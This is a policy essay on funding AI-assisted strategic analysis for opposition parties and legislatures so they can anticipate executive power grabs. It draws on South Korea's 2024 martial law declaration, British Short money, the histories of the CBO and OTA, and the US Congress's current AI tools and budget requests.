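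The warning could also have rushed the plotters, which would have made them easier to stop. Before the declaration, Kim Yong-hyun told people around him that information seemed to be leaking, and The Korea Times' *Former defense minister warned of leaks before martial law declaration, reports say* (2024) suggests that this may have hurried the operation. However, there is no evidence that he was thinking of Kim Min-seok's claims, which had been public for months.

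### What AI analysis could have added

The AI systems of 2024 were much weaker than today's, so it is more useful to ask what a current system could do with the same public record. This is hard to test directly because any recent model was trained on accounts of the declaration and would "predict" it for that reason.

The most obvious task would have been to check the argument about school ties. The nominee said such pairs of officials had served before. An AI system could have listed every defence minister and counterintelligence commander since South Korea became a democracy in the late 1980s, looked up their schools, and reported how often the schools had matched and what happened afterwards. Several harmless cases would have shown that the party's main evidence was weak, while finding no such pairs would have shown that the nominee's answer to the Assembly was false, which would have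 been worth knowing before the vote on any further appointments.

AI could also have connected events that people followed separately. In October 2024 North Korea publicly accused the South of flying drones over Pyongyang and gave dates. The South Korean military declined to confirm it. The flights might have had an innocent explanation, as a response to the balloons full of rubbish that North Korea had been sending across the border. The court that convicted Yoon in June 2026 rejected this explanation partly because some flights took place when there were no balloons. The balloon launches were public too, so an analyst could have compared the two sets of dates that October. The mismatch would have given the Assembly's defence committee a precise question to ask the minister, though it would not have proved a plot.

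A system could then have estimated the probability of martial law. South Korea's previous period of martial law ended in 1981 (Won, 2025, *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*), and the 43 years without it since then give a starting estimate of about 2 percent a year. If the new appointments were three times as likely under a president who was considering martial law as under one who was not, and the talk of "anti-state forces" was one and a half times as likely, the estimate rises to about 8 percent. Both multipliers are guesses, and a committee should debate them. Even so, an estimate of about one in twelve, attributed mostly to the new appointments, would have been easier to defend in September than a claim to know of a secret plan.

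An 8 percent risk justifies preparation that takes little effort. The party could have prepared a motion, a way to reach every member within minutes, and a map of the ways into the compound. It could have asked lawyers whether a vote would count if members held it in another building or online. It could also have written a short public statement to soldiers on why an order to remove lawmakers was illegal. AI could draft most of this in an afternoon, although a lawyer would have to check it and someone would have to rehearse it. In July 2025 the Assembly changed the law to keep soldiers and police out of its buildings unless the Speaker allows them in. An analyst who had asked in September 2024 how a president might stop the vote could have suggested that rule then.

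Such preparations would be a target, since a list of entrances and contact numbers is valuable to the police and the counterintelligence command was part of the plot. A party would have to keep this material off any system that the government could search.

AI could have done little about secrecy. Most of Yoon's senior aides reportedly did not know about the declaration in advance. Two days beforehand, a serving intelligence commander and his predecessor discussed the preparations in a burger restaurant, and reading decrees would not have uncovered that conversation. A model might also have repeated Kim Boo-kyum's mistake, since Li and colleagues found that models do poorly with unstable leaders. An analysis of Yoon's incentives alone would have led to the conclusion that martial law made no sense for him.

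AI would not have made the party more credible either. *Making Sense of South Korea's Senseless Martial Law Declaration* notes that almost nobody expected the declaration and that most people attributed Kim Min-seok's warning to partisanship. They would have said the same of a computer forecast that his party had paid for and chosen to publish. The party might have helped its case by publishing its questions, its method and all its predictions, including the failed ones, every month, so that outsiders could judge the record. A party that expects to fight an election would find this difficult, because publishing a forecast that the president is probably harmless would help the president.

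By the five requirements, the Democratic Party was short of information and had no protection from retaliation, since Lee and Kim Min-seok were both on the arrest list. It had more authority to act than most opposition parties, because it controlled the Assembly. In a country where the president's party has a majority, the same warning could have led only to publicity, a court case, or an appeal to the consciences of government members.

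### How democracies already pay for opposition analysis

South Korea's parties had adequate public funding for research. The state subsidises them, and the law requires each recipient to spend at least 30 percent of its regular subsidy on a policy institute. Many other democracies also fund the opposition in some form, reasoning that it lacks the civil service analysis available to ministers.

In Britain the main grant is Short money, named after Edward Short, the minister who introduced it in 1975. It goes to opposition parties in the House of Commons that won at least two seats at the last general election, or one seat and more than 150,000 votes. In 2024–25 a party received about £22,000 for each seat and about £45 for every 200 votes, with separate limits for parties that have five seats or fewer. The leader of the largest opposition party received about £1 million more to run an office,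 and the parties shared a smaller sum for travel. The rates normally rise with inflation each April. Parties may spend the money only on parliamentary work, and an auditor must certify this every year.

The total is roughly £9 million to £10 million a year. The government's majority can change the scheme by a simple vote in the Commons, and in 2015 ministers announced a 19 percent cut. They dropped the plan the following spring after the opposition parties protested, but no court or independent body would have stopped them.

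Short money pays for staff but gives them no access to government information. British opposition parties depend on conventions such as access talks for that. Before a general election, the prime minister can allow senior civil servants to meet the opposition in confidence and hear how it would organise the government. These talks began in 1964, and Rishi Sunak authorised them in January 2024, six months before he lost office. The officials mostly listen, and they don't advise on policy or reveal what ministers are planning.

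The leader of the opposition may also receive secret briefings on national security, usually on Privy Council terms, which means promising not to repeat them. These briefings are useful in a war or after a terrorist attack, but they are a flawed defence against a self-coup because the prime minister decides whether to give them and what they contain. A leader who heard something alarming could not pass it to the party's analysts, let alone enter it into an AI system.

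Germany is more generous. Parties with at least 5 percent of the seats in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, can form parliamentary groups, and a statute entitles these groups to public money. Each group receives a fixed sum plus an amount for every member, and groups outside the government get a supplement. Together the groups receive more than €100 million a year, about ten times as much as Short money, although this total includes the groups that support the government. They may not spend the money on party work such as campaigning, and the federal audit office checks their accounts. Unlike a small British party, a German opposition group could hire several AI specialists without asking for a new grant.

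The fixed basic sum is the more useful idea to copy. Monitoring the government's decrees costs a party with four seats about as much as it costs one with a hundred, so a grant that depends mostly on the party's size leaves small parties unable to afford it.

### What an AI allowance would cost

Eight British opposition parties qualified for Short money after the July 2024 general election. The largest were the Conservatives, with 121 seats, and the Liberal Democrats, with 72. An allowance that gave each party a modest capacity for AI strategic analysis might cost about £2.3 million a year.

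| Item | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | Four for the largest party, two for the second, one for each of the other six, at £90,000 each including pension and tax | £1,080,000 |
| Weekly forecasts | 200 questions a week for each party at $8 a question, with £1 worth $1.30 | £512,000 |
| Reading documents and legal drafting | £100,000 of model use for the largest party, £50,000 for the second, £25,000 for each of the others | £300,000 |
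| Reserve system | One open-weight model on Parliament's own computers, with two engineers | £400,000 |
| Total | | £2,292,000 |

This would increase Short money by about a quarter, or about 3 pence a year per UK resident. The price per question is what Astral Codex Ten paid for its sample forecast. The other figures are rough, and staffing affects the total most. One more analyst for every party would add £720,000, and doubling all the model use would add £812,000. Forethought's rule of equal access would require matching the government's computing power, but the estimate does not attempt this, and nobody outside government could price it.

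How Parliament divided the money would matter more than the total. If it divided the money by seats alone, the Social Democratic and Labour Party, a Northern Irish party with two seats, would get about £21,000, which would not pay for a quarter of an analyst. The table therefore gives every party at least one person.

The eight parties should be free to choose different models. A single contract for all of them would be cheaper, but a single failure could then affect the whole opposition. The reserve system carries some of the same risk, which is acceptable because the parties would use it only if a supplier cut them off.

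### Whether the public should equip parties

The practical objection is that parties would use the tools to win elections, and they would if nobody stopped them. Existing grants have the same problem. Germany's audit office, for example, has repeatedly criticised parliamentary groups for publicity that looked like campaigning.

AI makes it slightly easier to keep public funding from being spent on campaign work, because the system can record every question. An auditor could read a random sample each year and demand repayment for any campaign work. The auditor would have to answer to parliament, because a government that could read the opposition's questions would learn what the opposition suspected. Even then, analysts might avoid sensitive questions because the auditor might read them. A sensible compromise would be to ban the obvious campaign uses, such as drafting advertisements and choosing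 which voters to target, and to accept that some of the analysis will still help the opposition in the next election, since the governing party gets a similar advantage from its own advisers.

Choosing which parties qualify is harder. Any threshold based on the last election favours established parties. In July 2024 Reform UK won 14 percent of the British vote but only five seats, and a party founded since then would get nothing however popular it became. Forethought's worry about large gaps in capability is a reason to set a low threshold, but a very low one would attract parties that exist mainly to collect the grant. Britain's test of two seats, or one seat and 150,000 votes, seems reasonable for this purpose. Tracking popularity precisely matters less if every recipient gets a basic sum.

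Some parties that receive publicly funded analysts might want to dismantle democracy. Germany has a procedure for denying state funding to such parties, and in January 2024 its Constitutional Court used it to exclude Die Heimat, a small neo-Nazi party formerly known as the NPD, for six years. The procedure is slow, demands a lot of evidence and leaves difficult cases open. The largest opposition group in the Bundestag elected in 2025 was the Alternative for Germany, which the domestic intelligence agency classified as extremist that May. The party went to court to contest the label.

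The intelligence agency belongs to the interior ministry, so its opinion should not decide which parties get funding. In South Korea, for example, Yoon called his opponents "anti-state forces", and a rule that let the executive withhold analysis from anti-democratic parties would have let him withhold it from the party that was warning about him. Only a court should be able to exclude a party, and only after a public hearing. Until then, the extra danger from funding an extremist party's analysts seems small, because the party could buy much the same models commercially. The state would still be paying the party's staff, which many voters would reasonably dislike.

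If anyone can buy these models, large parties may need little subsidy for them. The weekly forecasts in the estimate cost £64,000 a year for each party, which a large party could raise from a few donors. The subsidy is more necessary for analysts, who account for nearly half the total and whom a party would cut first when it needed money for an election. A parliament with little to spend should therefore pay for analysts first and let the larger parties buy their own models. Even for the models, donors are an imperfect substitute for public funding, because a rich supporter who paid for a party's strategic analysis might expect to influence it.

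The money could instead go to a nonpartisan office, which would be more credible, and one team would cost less than eight. But such an office would have found it very hard to say in September 2024 that the president's old schoolmates were taking over the army. Its staff would have worried about their reputation for neutrality, and the ruling party would have attacked their budget. A party can voice a suspicion early because everyone already assumes it is biased. The party could raise the suspicion, and the neutral office could then check the parts that can be settled from public records, such as the school histories or the dates of the drone flights. People would then have taken Kim Min-seok's warning more seriously, or he would have learned sooner that it was weak.

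Private foundations are unlikely to fund an analysis unit inside a single opposition party. Longview Philanthropy's ban on partisan proposals is understandable, since a foundation that helped one side would lose the other's trust. A project that offered every party in a parliament the same tools and training might have met the rules, but it would have had to persuade rival parties, including the president's, to take part. The realistic sources of money for a single party's unit are the party's donors and the taxpayer.

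## Two earlier experiments: the Congressional Budget Office and the Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress has twice set up a neutral office to avoid relying on the executive's experts. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to warn it about the effects of new technology. In 1974 it created the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) to estimate what the government would spend and collect. CBO still supplies the figures that Congress argues over, but OTA closed after Congress stopped funding it in 1995. The two offices are the best-documented attempts by a legislature to develop its own foresight, though neither had the job of watching for a power grab.

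### Nixon and the budget figures

President Richard Nixon refused to spend large sums that Congress had approved. In October 1972, for example, Congress overrode his veto of a law that provided $11 billion for sewage works over two years. The next month he released only $5 billion of it. Earlier presidents had also held money back, but rarely on this scale or to shrink programmes they disliked. Congress found it hard to argue with Nixon about what the country could afford, because most of its budget figures came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which works for the president.

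Legislators had the same complaint about technology. Representative Chuck Mosher told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies", according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*.

Even CBO's critics, such as the spending watchdog OpenTheBooks, trace the office to Nixon's refusals to spend money Congress had approved. The Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974 created CBO and also limited the president's power to withhold money. A president who wanted to cancel spending now had to ask Congress and release the money if Congress did not agree within 45 days. The House passed the final version 401 to 6 and the Senate 75 to 0. Nixon signed it four weeks before he resigned over Watergate. A stronger president might have fought it, so a legislature that wants its own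 AI strategic analysis would do well to have a bill ready for when the president is weak.

CBO has lasted better than the limits on withholding money that Congress has approved. Co-Equal, an organisation that works to strengthen Congress, says the current administration has repeatedly withheld such money. CBO can estimate the effect on the budget but has no power to make anyone release the money.

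### Who controls CBO

Under the U.S. Code (2024), the Speaker of the House and the Senate's president pro tempore, its senior majority member, must appoint CBO's director without regard to party, and the president has no say. The term lasts four years and ends on 3 January of the year before a presidential election, according to PolicyRisk's *§601 Establishment* (2026). The present term therefore ends on 3 January 2027, although a director can stay until the leaders name a successor. Phillip Swagel has been director since June 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Budget Office* (2019). Either chamber can remove the director by a simple resolution, so a president whose party controls one chamber has an indirect way to remove a director whose forecasts are unwelcome.

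The law also requires executive agencies to give CBO any data its director considers necessary, unless disclosure would be illegal. This works well for tax receipts and benefit claims, which agencies have little reason to hide, but it would work less well for orders to the police. CBO cannot issue subpoenas, so if an agency refused, the office would have to ask a committee to compel it to comply.

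In *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Request for Appropriations*, Swagel asked for $76.3 million for fiscal 2027, $1.5 million more than in 2026. About 85 percent would go to pay and benefits. The office had 274 employees in March 2026, so its 2026 budget came to about $273,000 per employee, which is a useful guide to what a skilled, neutral office costs.

### Whether its forecasts are better than the executive's

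Despite CBO's independence, its periodic reviews of its own record have found that its two-year economic forecasts are about as accurate as the executive's, although the executive's longer forecasts have tended to be more optimistic than CBO's.

In September 2025 CBO expected the economy to grow by 1.4 percent that year, while the Federal Reserve expected 1.6 percent and OMB 1.8 percent, according to American Action Forum's *How CBO's Latest Economic Projections Compare to Other Forecasts*. In January 2026 the Congressional Budget Office (2026) estimated that growth had been 1.9 percent, so OMB's forecast was the closest of the three. CBO had also forecast 1.9 percent in January 2025, so revising its forecast made it less accurate. For later years, Econbrowser's *CBO, CEA-OMB-Treasury, and SPF GDP Forecasts* shows the administration's GDP forecasts well above those of both CBO and private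 forecasters.

These comparisons are slightly unfair to both sides because the Congressional Budget Office (2025) assumes that current laws will generally stay the same, whereas a president's forecasters usually assume that the president's programme will pass.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *The Accuracy of CBO's Budget Projections for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives average errors of about 6 percent for revenue and 3 percent for spending. Six percent of federal revenue is roughly $300 billion. An opinion article from RealClearMarkets (2026) argues that Congress should be very sceptical of such figures, and that CBO's habit of underestimating revenue encourages tax increases. It notes that CBO underestimated corporate tax receipts by 25 percent in 2022, though that was one volatile tax in an unusual year. The complaint about repeated underestimates is still reasonable, because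 errors that are usually in the same direction favour one party's policies.

Independence seems to have helped Congress mainly by giving it a second forecast, rather than a more accurate one. A second forecast is still worth having, because a president who controls the only one can choose a convenient number without anyone else being able to show it.

CBO's second opinion mattered in 1994, after President Bill Clinton proposed health insurance for every American. The White House said the plan would cut deficits by nearly $60 billion over six years. That February, CBO's director, Robert Reischauer, told Congress that it would add more than $70 billion to them. He also said that the compulsory premiums belonged in the federal budget, which made the plan look like a huge tax and spending programme. Democrats could not dismiss the estimate as a Republican attack, because Democratic leaders had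 appointed Reischauer. The plan died that year without a vote in either chamber. Insurers' advertising and divisions among Democrats may have hurt it more than the estimate did, but its supporters could no longer say that it would save money.

CBO has less influence when the majority agrees to ignore it. In 2025 the office estimated that the Republicans' tax and spending act would add $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years. Senate Republicans passed the act using a different baseline, which treated expiring tax cuts as permanent, so that extending them seemed to cost nothing.

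### The 2025 breach

In autumn 2025 CBO learned that an intruder had accessed some of its emails. Its network holds private messages with legislators and their staff, including some about national security bills, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Congressional Budget Office Systems Hacked, Probe Underway* (2025). The chairman of the House Budget Committee blamed a "complex foreign actor", according to The Record's *Congressional Budget Office implementing new security controls following cyberattack*. Newsday reported that CBO did not confirm this at the time.

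After the messages were stolen, some congressional offices cut back their email with CBO, according to a Washington Post source cited in Newser's *Suspected Foreign Hackers Breach CBO Systems* (2025). Swagel told the Senate that the office expected to commit more than $7.1 million to cybersecurity in 2026, nearly a tenth of its budget. Congress gave it an extra $2.75 million for this, but the office still had to plan for about six fewer staff.

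If hackers will go to this trouble for an office that studies budgets, they would surely try to break into one that studies how a president might seize power, where even the list of questions would be worth stealing. A small office would struggle to pay for security, because much of the cost is the same however few staff it has. It could share the systems of a larger legislative body, but one intrusion could then expose both.

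An AI analysis office would also have to decide whom to call after a cyberattack. The FBI and the government's main civilian cybersecurity agency are both part of the executive branch. CBO could accept their help with little worry, but an office that suspected the president would be giving the president's investigators access to its files. It should therefore have its own security contractor and delete old questions it no longer needs.

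### What OTA did

*The Technology Assessment Act of 1972* required OTA to provide "early indications" of the good and bad effects of technology. This is closer than CBO's work to what an office watching for power grabs would do. OTA had to notice a development before it became a political issue, work out where it might lead, and compare ways to respond. It usually set out several options and left the choice to Congress.

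A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, governed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). The board appointed the director for up to six years, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. OTA could demand information from executive agencies, and its board could issue subpoenas by majority vote. Committee chairs made most of the requests for studies, though the board or the director could also start one.

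OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Its permanent staff could not exceed 143 for most of its last decade, so it relied heavily on contractors and panels of outside experts. It produced about 750 reports and papers on subjects from medicine to weapons. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) quotes Senator Charles Grassley as saying in the 1995 budget debate that 58 percent of OTA's staff had doctorates.

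The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) took years to earn both parties' trust. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) describes how, early on, board members placed their own aides inside OTA and a newspaper columnist accused Senator Edward Kennedy of taking it over. By 1977 the first director and the board's Republican vice chair had both quit. The board then stopped choosing staff and expert panels, and John Gibbons, who became director in 1979, kept the office out of party disputes.

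In 1984 the Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw a paper that cast doubt on whether President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would work. Gibbons sent the paper to three outside reviewers, who supported it, and refused the request. The Congressional Research Service reports that the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused the staff of trying to discredit the shield and called the reviewers unsympathetic to missile defence. The foundation also said the paper disclosed sensitive information. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA was obsessed with proving Reagan wrong. Rush Holt, a physicist who later served in Congress as a Democrat, thought the office had simply reported that the technology would not work as claimed.

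The paper's critics had a fair complaint about procedure, since the board had neither requested nor reviewed the paper. But an office that checks a president's claims will sometimes find them false, and the president's supporters will then call it biased. An office that studied power grabs would face that accusation over almost every important report.

An even more common complaint was that OTA was slow. Participants in a 2018 Georgetown Law workshop said its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said they often arrived after Congress had decided. Much of the delay came from the panels and reviews that made the reports credible. AI could do the reading and drafting in days, but people would still need time to argue through their disagreements. An office watching for power grabs might therefore publish quick, provisional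 notes and keep the full panels for subjects that can wait, such as weaknesses in emergency law.

### How Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers in the November 1994 elections and promised to shrink the government, starting with Congress. Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker, particularly disliked OTA, according to Duffany. The House did not appoint its half of the board. Ron Packard, who managed the bill that funded Congress, praised OTA's staff but said that other agencies did much the same work. Attempts to save part of the office by moving it into the Congressional Research Service failed, and Congress gave OTA $3.6 million to close down. Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so OTA still legally exists.

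Granger Morgan, an engineer who had worked at OTA, thought the office was small and got little attention in the rush to make cuts. The Federation of American Scientists blames a lack of demand, because too few members of Congress had ever used the office. These explanations are compatible, since Gingrich's party had a motive to close OTA and most legislators could do without it. The office closed within a year of a hostile majority taking control of Congress, more than ten years after its quarrel with Reagan.

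The same Republican Congress that closed OTA insisted in November 1995 that Clinton accept CBO's estimates as the test of a balanced budget. Many Republicans distrusted CBO too, but they needed its numbers. CBO must estimate the cost of nearly every bill that a committee approves, so closing it would disrupt Congress's ordinary work, whereas no step in that work required an OTA report.

### Attempts to bring it back

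Since 1995 legislators have tried several times to reopen OTA, usually by asking for a small sum to restart it or by proposing a renamed office with a revised mission.

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | The House approves $6 million for OTA | The final law contains no money |
| 2019–2020 | House bill to update OTA, with 50 Democratic cosponsors and one Republican | Does not advance |
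| 2021–2022 | The same bill, with 31 cosponsors | Does not advance |
| 2023–2024 | The same bill, with 11 cosponsors | Does not advance |
| May 2025 | 34 House Democrats request $6 million | No money |
| October 2026 | H.R. 10946, introduced by four Democrats and one Republican | Lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

The latest bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology. It would have to answer questions within two weeks, a response to the old complaint about speed (Will 2026, *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway*). Experts might join on leave from universities or industry for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request, $6 million, would pay for about 22 people at CBO's average cost per employee. Zach Graves, a researcher who has long argued for a new office, told Transformer that an equivalent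 of the old OTA would now cost closer to $100 million a year (*How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*).

The bill seems unlikely to pass. It had only about two months left when its sponsors introduced it. In May 2026 a House committee approved its annual bill to fund Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch*, and the Service's list of support agencies for that year does not include a technology assessment office. Bloomberg Government's *House Committee Advances $7.3 Billion Legislative Branch Bill* (2026) reports that the funding bill would also cut $200 million from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor.

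The main argument against a new office is that GAO's technology team has taken over much of OTA's work since 2019. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing" but not a full replacement. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology has drafted two related bills. The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* would make the team permanent and expand its search for emerging technologies. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* would give Congress a science and technology adviser. Executive agencies would have to give the adviser information on request, unless the law prohibited it.

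The case for OTA has changed since 1972, when its founders wanted to question the executive's experts. Today's supporters worry more about the technology companies. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, complains that the six largest firms employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress. In Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), the sponsors mostly stress the need for unbiased advice on AI, energy and biotechnology. The new office could probably explain how an AI system works, but experts on a year's leave from industry would be a poor choice to study how a president might use one. Supporters of a separate Congressional AI Research Office would also have to make it useful enough that legislators would want to keep it open.

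### From budgets to power grabs

Critics can measure CBO's errors because the Treasury publishes the actual figures every year. The 6 percent average error for revenue comes from 42 years of projections, from 1983 to 2024. Nobody could build a comparable record for forecasts of power grabs. If one analyst put the chance of a self-coup at 2 percent a year and another put it at 0.5 percent, 42 years without a self-coup would favour the lower estimate by only about 1.9 to one, or (0.995 ÷ 0.98)<sup>42</sup>, which is too little to settle which analyst to trust.

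A power grab is also harder to recognise than a deficit. Republicans and Democrats disagree about why revenue fell short but accept the total, whereas the two sides in a power grab usually disagree about whether the leader broke the law. Even in South Korea, where soldiers broke into parliament, courts and prosecutors still dispute when the planning began. A correct warning can also look wrong later, because a president who reads it may abandon the plan.

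An AI office could build a record on smaller questions with clear answers, such as whether the president will replace the head of an election agency before June, whether a ministry will release certain funds by the legal deadline, or whether an emergency order will last more than thirty days. If the office gave each of 40 such events in a year a 10 percent chance, about four should happen. If ten happened, it would have good reason to think its forecasts were too low, because well-judged forecasts of independent events would produce ten or more only about once in 200 years. Legislators could then judge the office by its record rather than its reputation. It might still be wrong about the rare event that matters most, because forecasting a plot is different from forecasting routine decisions.

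CBO's method assumes that policy will stay roughly the same, which is a fair way to estimate the cost of a bill but a weakness that an AI office should not copy. In January 2025 CBO projected $76 billion in customs duties for the fiscal year, and the government collected $195 billion. CBO attributes almost all of the difference to tariff changes that the administration made itself. In a self-coup, a person with many powers to act alone departs from current law. An AI office should therefore start by asking what the president could order immediately without anyone else's approval, and who would have to obey.

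CBO's routine cost estimates are a better model. Whenever a committee approved a bill that gave the executive new emergency, policing or surveillance powers, an AI office could publish a short note on how a president might misuse them. For example, the office might point out that the president alone decides when an emergency begins, that the emergency has no end date, and that nobody has a clear right to challenge it in court. Legislators could check each point against the bill's text without relying on a forecast about the current president. The work is mostly comparing statutes, which suits current AI systems. Publishing these notes regularly would also make the office part of Congress's routine, as cost estimates did for CBO. Because a note could show a president how to misuse the powers, the office might report the most dangerous loopholes to the committee privately and let it fix the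 bill before publishing them.

OTA's evenly divided board would be harder to copy. It made the office credible to both parties, but a subpoena needed a majority of the board, so at least one member of the president's party had to agree. That rule is reasonable for a subject like acid rain, but it would give the president's party a veto over the most important inquiries into the president. A better rule might let either party's members order an analysis and require a majority only to publish it or to issue a subpoena. The president's party could still block publication, but the legislators who asked for the analysis would know what it said.

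No such rule would protect the office's budget from a hostile majority. Congress could guarantee the money for several years at a time, though a later Congress could cancel it. Regular work for both parties would probably protect the budget better, because members who used the office's notes on their own bills would have a reason to defend the office even if they disliked its views on the president.

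## The US Congress: the AI tools it has and the research office proposed for it

Both chambers of Congress already give their staff commercial chatbots, which most people there use for drafting, research and sorting mail. The chatbots could do a fair amount of strategic analysis, but hardly anyone in Congress has the job of doing it, and newer tools can take a long time to be approved. The most detailed proposal for a specialised office to support Congress comes from Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. The office would mainly judge the executive's AI systems before the executive could use them. That work overlaps with anticipating a power grab but requires different staff.

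### What staff may use

The House adopted its AI policy in September 2024. Its staff may use Microsoft's Copilot, ChatGPT, Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The rules bar them from entering sensitive material such as constituents' personal details, making deepfakes, or letting AI decide personnel matters or finalise legislation. The House bought 6,000 Copilot licences in 2025, and by August 2026 staff were using about half of them.

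The Senate moved more slowly. In 2023 it allowed chatbots only for research and for work with non-sensitive data. In October 2025 it added a stricter level of approval for tools that handle official Senate data, as FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data* explains. In March 2026 the office of the sergeant at arms, which runs the Senate's security and much of its technology, approved Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT at that level. Every Senate employee gets Copilot and a free licence for one of the other two. The approval memo, published in full in 404 Media's *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot for Use*, leaves out Claude without giving a reason. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was in a legal dispute with the Defense Department that month.

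An AI agent would be more useful than a chatbot for watching the executive, because it can carry out a series of tasks by itself. It could collect each day's orders and appointments and compare them with the previous month's, whereas Copilot can use only what a Senate employee gives it. Hemingway (2026) told senators in April that the sergeant at arms would review agents in fiscal 2027, and that more than 40 reviews of other tools were already in progress (*Testimony of the Honorable Jennifer A. Hemingway*). In September NPR reported that the Senate still barred its offices from more advanced tools.

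Copilot in the House is also designed to refuse political requests. In one response that a staffer shared, it declined to criticise parties, politicians or political groups. The restriction is sensible for a taxpayer-funded tool, but an analysis of how a named president could delay an election comes close to criticising a politician, so Copilot might refuse to write it or produce something too vague to use. House staff could switch to ChatGPT or Claude. A committee that plans to rely on Copilot should test it on such questions well before an emergency.

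Staff also handle AI carelessly. In summer 2026 an aide to Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, pasted in a chatbot's answer as the summary of an amendment to the annual defence bill. The text went into the public record with a time stamp and the words "Claude responded". The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026), a Washington Post investigation, found that this broke no House rule. Most of the staff interviewed did not know the rules, and nobody could name a case of either chamber disciplining someone for breaking them.

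Luna's summary did no harm, but an aide who misses a stray first line could also fail to notice that a month of decrees is missing. Secrecy is a bigger worry. Another aide told the reporters about loading years of contacts and text messages into a personal Claude account. If a committee's staff put a study of the president's options into such an account, the executive might be able to get it from the supplier with a court order.

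Some offices are stricter. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, requires AI training, forbids staff to upload personal information, and holds unannounced inspections. A committee doing strategic analysis would need rules at least this strict, and would also need someone to check every factual claim against the original document.

### Approval delays

The House can take more than a year to approve a new tool, and some applications never get a formal answer. Aubrey Wilson describes these delays in *Testimony Related to the Legislative Branch's Strategic Investment in Artificial Intelligence Technology*. Wilson is a former House committee staffer who now works for the POPVOX Foundation, a nonprofit that helps legislatures use technology. The House puts every application through the same security review, whether it is for a minor update or a product that would read constituents' files.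 Developers release better models every few months, so a supplier may have already replaced a model by the time a committee gets permission to use it.

Wilson wants a faster route for low-risk tools and a full review for those that need sensitive data. The faster route would help with public documents, which make up most of the material for early warning, but less with the committee's private questions, which are sensitive even when every document behind them is public. After the theft of the Congressional Budget Office's emails in 2025, a careful review of any system that stores such questions seems worth some delay.

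The Senate is also considering AI models that run on its own computers, which would keep users' questions from going to outside companies. Hemingway asked for one data scientist to lead this work. One person could probably set up a basic system for a few committees, but not maintain a dependable service for the whole Senate.

### The trials with bill summaries

The Congressional Research Service, the part of the Library of Congress that answers legislators' questions, tried AI on one of its most routine tasks, summarizing bills. Over two years it used six language models to write 3,000 summaries and found less than 3 percent of them acceptable. It judged them on accuracy, coherence, relevance and objectivity, according to Legis1, a website that covers Congress. The Service also tried a commercial legal research product, which repeatedly invented material and cited cases incorrectly.

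The Service badly needs the help. FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform* reports that members had introduced more than 14,000 bills in the current Congress by May 2026 and that 12 people write the summaries, which works out to nearly 1,200 bills per person in under a year and a half. The Service now plans to use AI for separate steps of the work instead of asking a model for a finished summary, and to spend a year comparing ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Perplexity and Google's AI.

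The 3 percent figure probably understates what current models can do, since some of the tests are more than two years old. The standard was also very high. Robert Newlen, the acting Librarian of Congress, told a House hearing that the Service could not accept a single invented fact or bad citation. Wilson objects that no AI system can meet that standard, so expensive tools would go unused. Newlen has a point about summaries that Congress publishes as authoritative, but Wilson's view seems better for internal work that an expert will check.

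A warning system is closer to internal work. Suppose an AI system reads 1,000 new orders and flags 100 as possible preparations for a power grab, but only three of those are worth pursuing. At 20 minutes each, one person could check all 100 and find the three in about 33 hours, less than a working week. An accuracy rate too low for publishing summaries would be tolerable here. Missing a fourth important order would be a more serious error, and checking the flagged orders would not reveal it. A committee should therefore also have somebody read a random sample of the orders that the system did not flag.

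### The money requested for 2027

For the fiscal year that began on 1 October 2026, Congress received at least five requests for money to improve its use of AI.

| Request | Amount | What it would pay for |
|---|---|---|
| Library of Congress AI platform | $5.4 million | A secure system to develop AI models for legislative research and the Library's collections |
| Senate AI licences | $2.8 million | Continued access to chatbots for Senate staff |
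| Congressional Capacity and Technology Office | $1 million | Six people to train House members and staff |
| Experimentation fund | $650,000 | One-year trials at eight support agencies and offices |
| Faster reviews in the House | $500,000 | More people to assess new tools |
| Total | $10.35 million | |

The Library and the Senate sergeant at arms made the two largest requests. The other three came from Wilson's foundation, which has no official standing in the budget process. Its proposed experimentation fund would give the Congressional Budget Office $250,000, the Congressional Research Service $100,000, and six other offices $50,000 each. The smaller grants would not pay for an employee, but they would let staff compare two products before committing to either.

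The Library wants its own AI platform because staff cannot safely enter confidential legislative data into public chatbots or use it to train them. Newlen told a House subcommittee in March that the Library and Congress would both fall behind without their own platform, as Bloomberg Government's *Congress Must Fund AI to Boost Its Research, Librarian Says* (2026) reports. Newlen was also willing to develop a platform for all of Congress, which would save money but could expose every office to the same failure.

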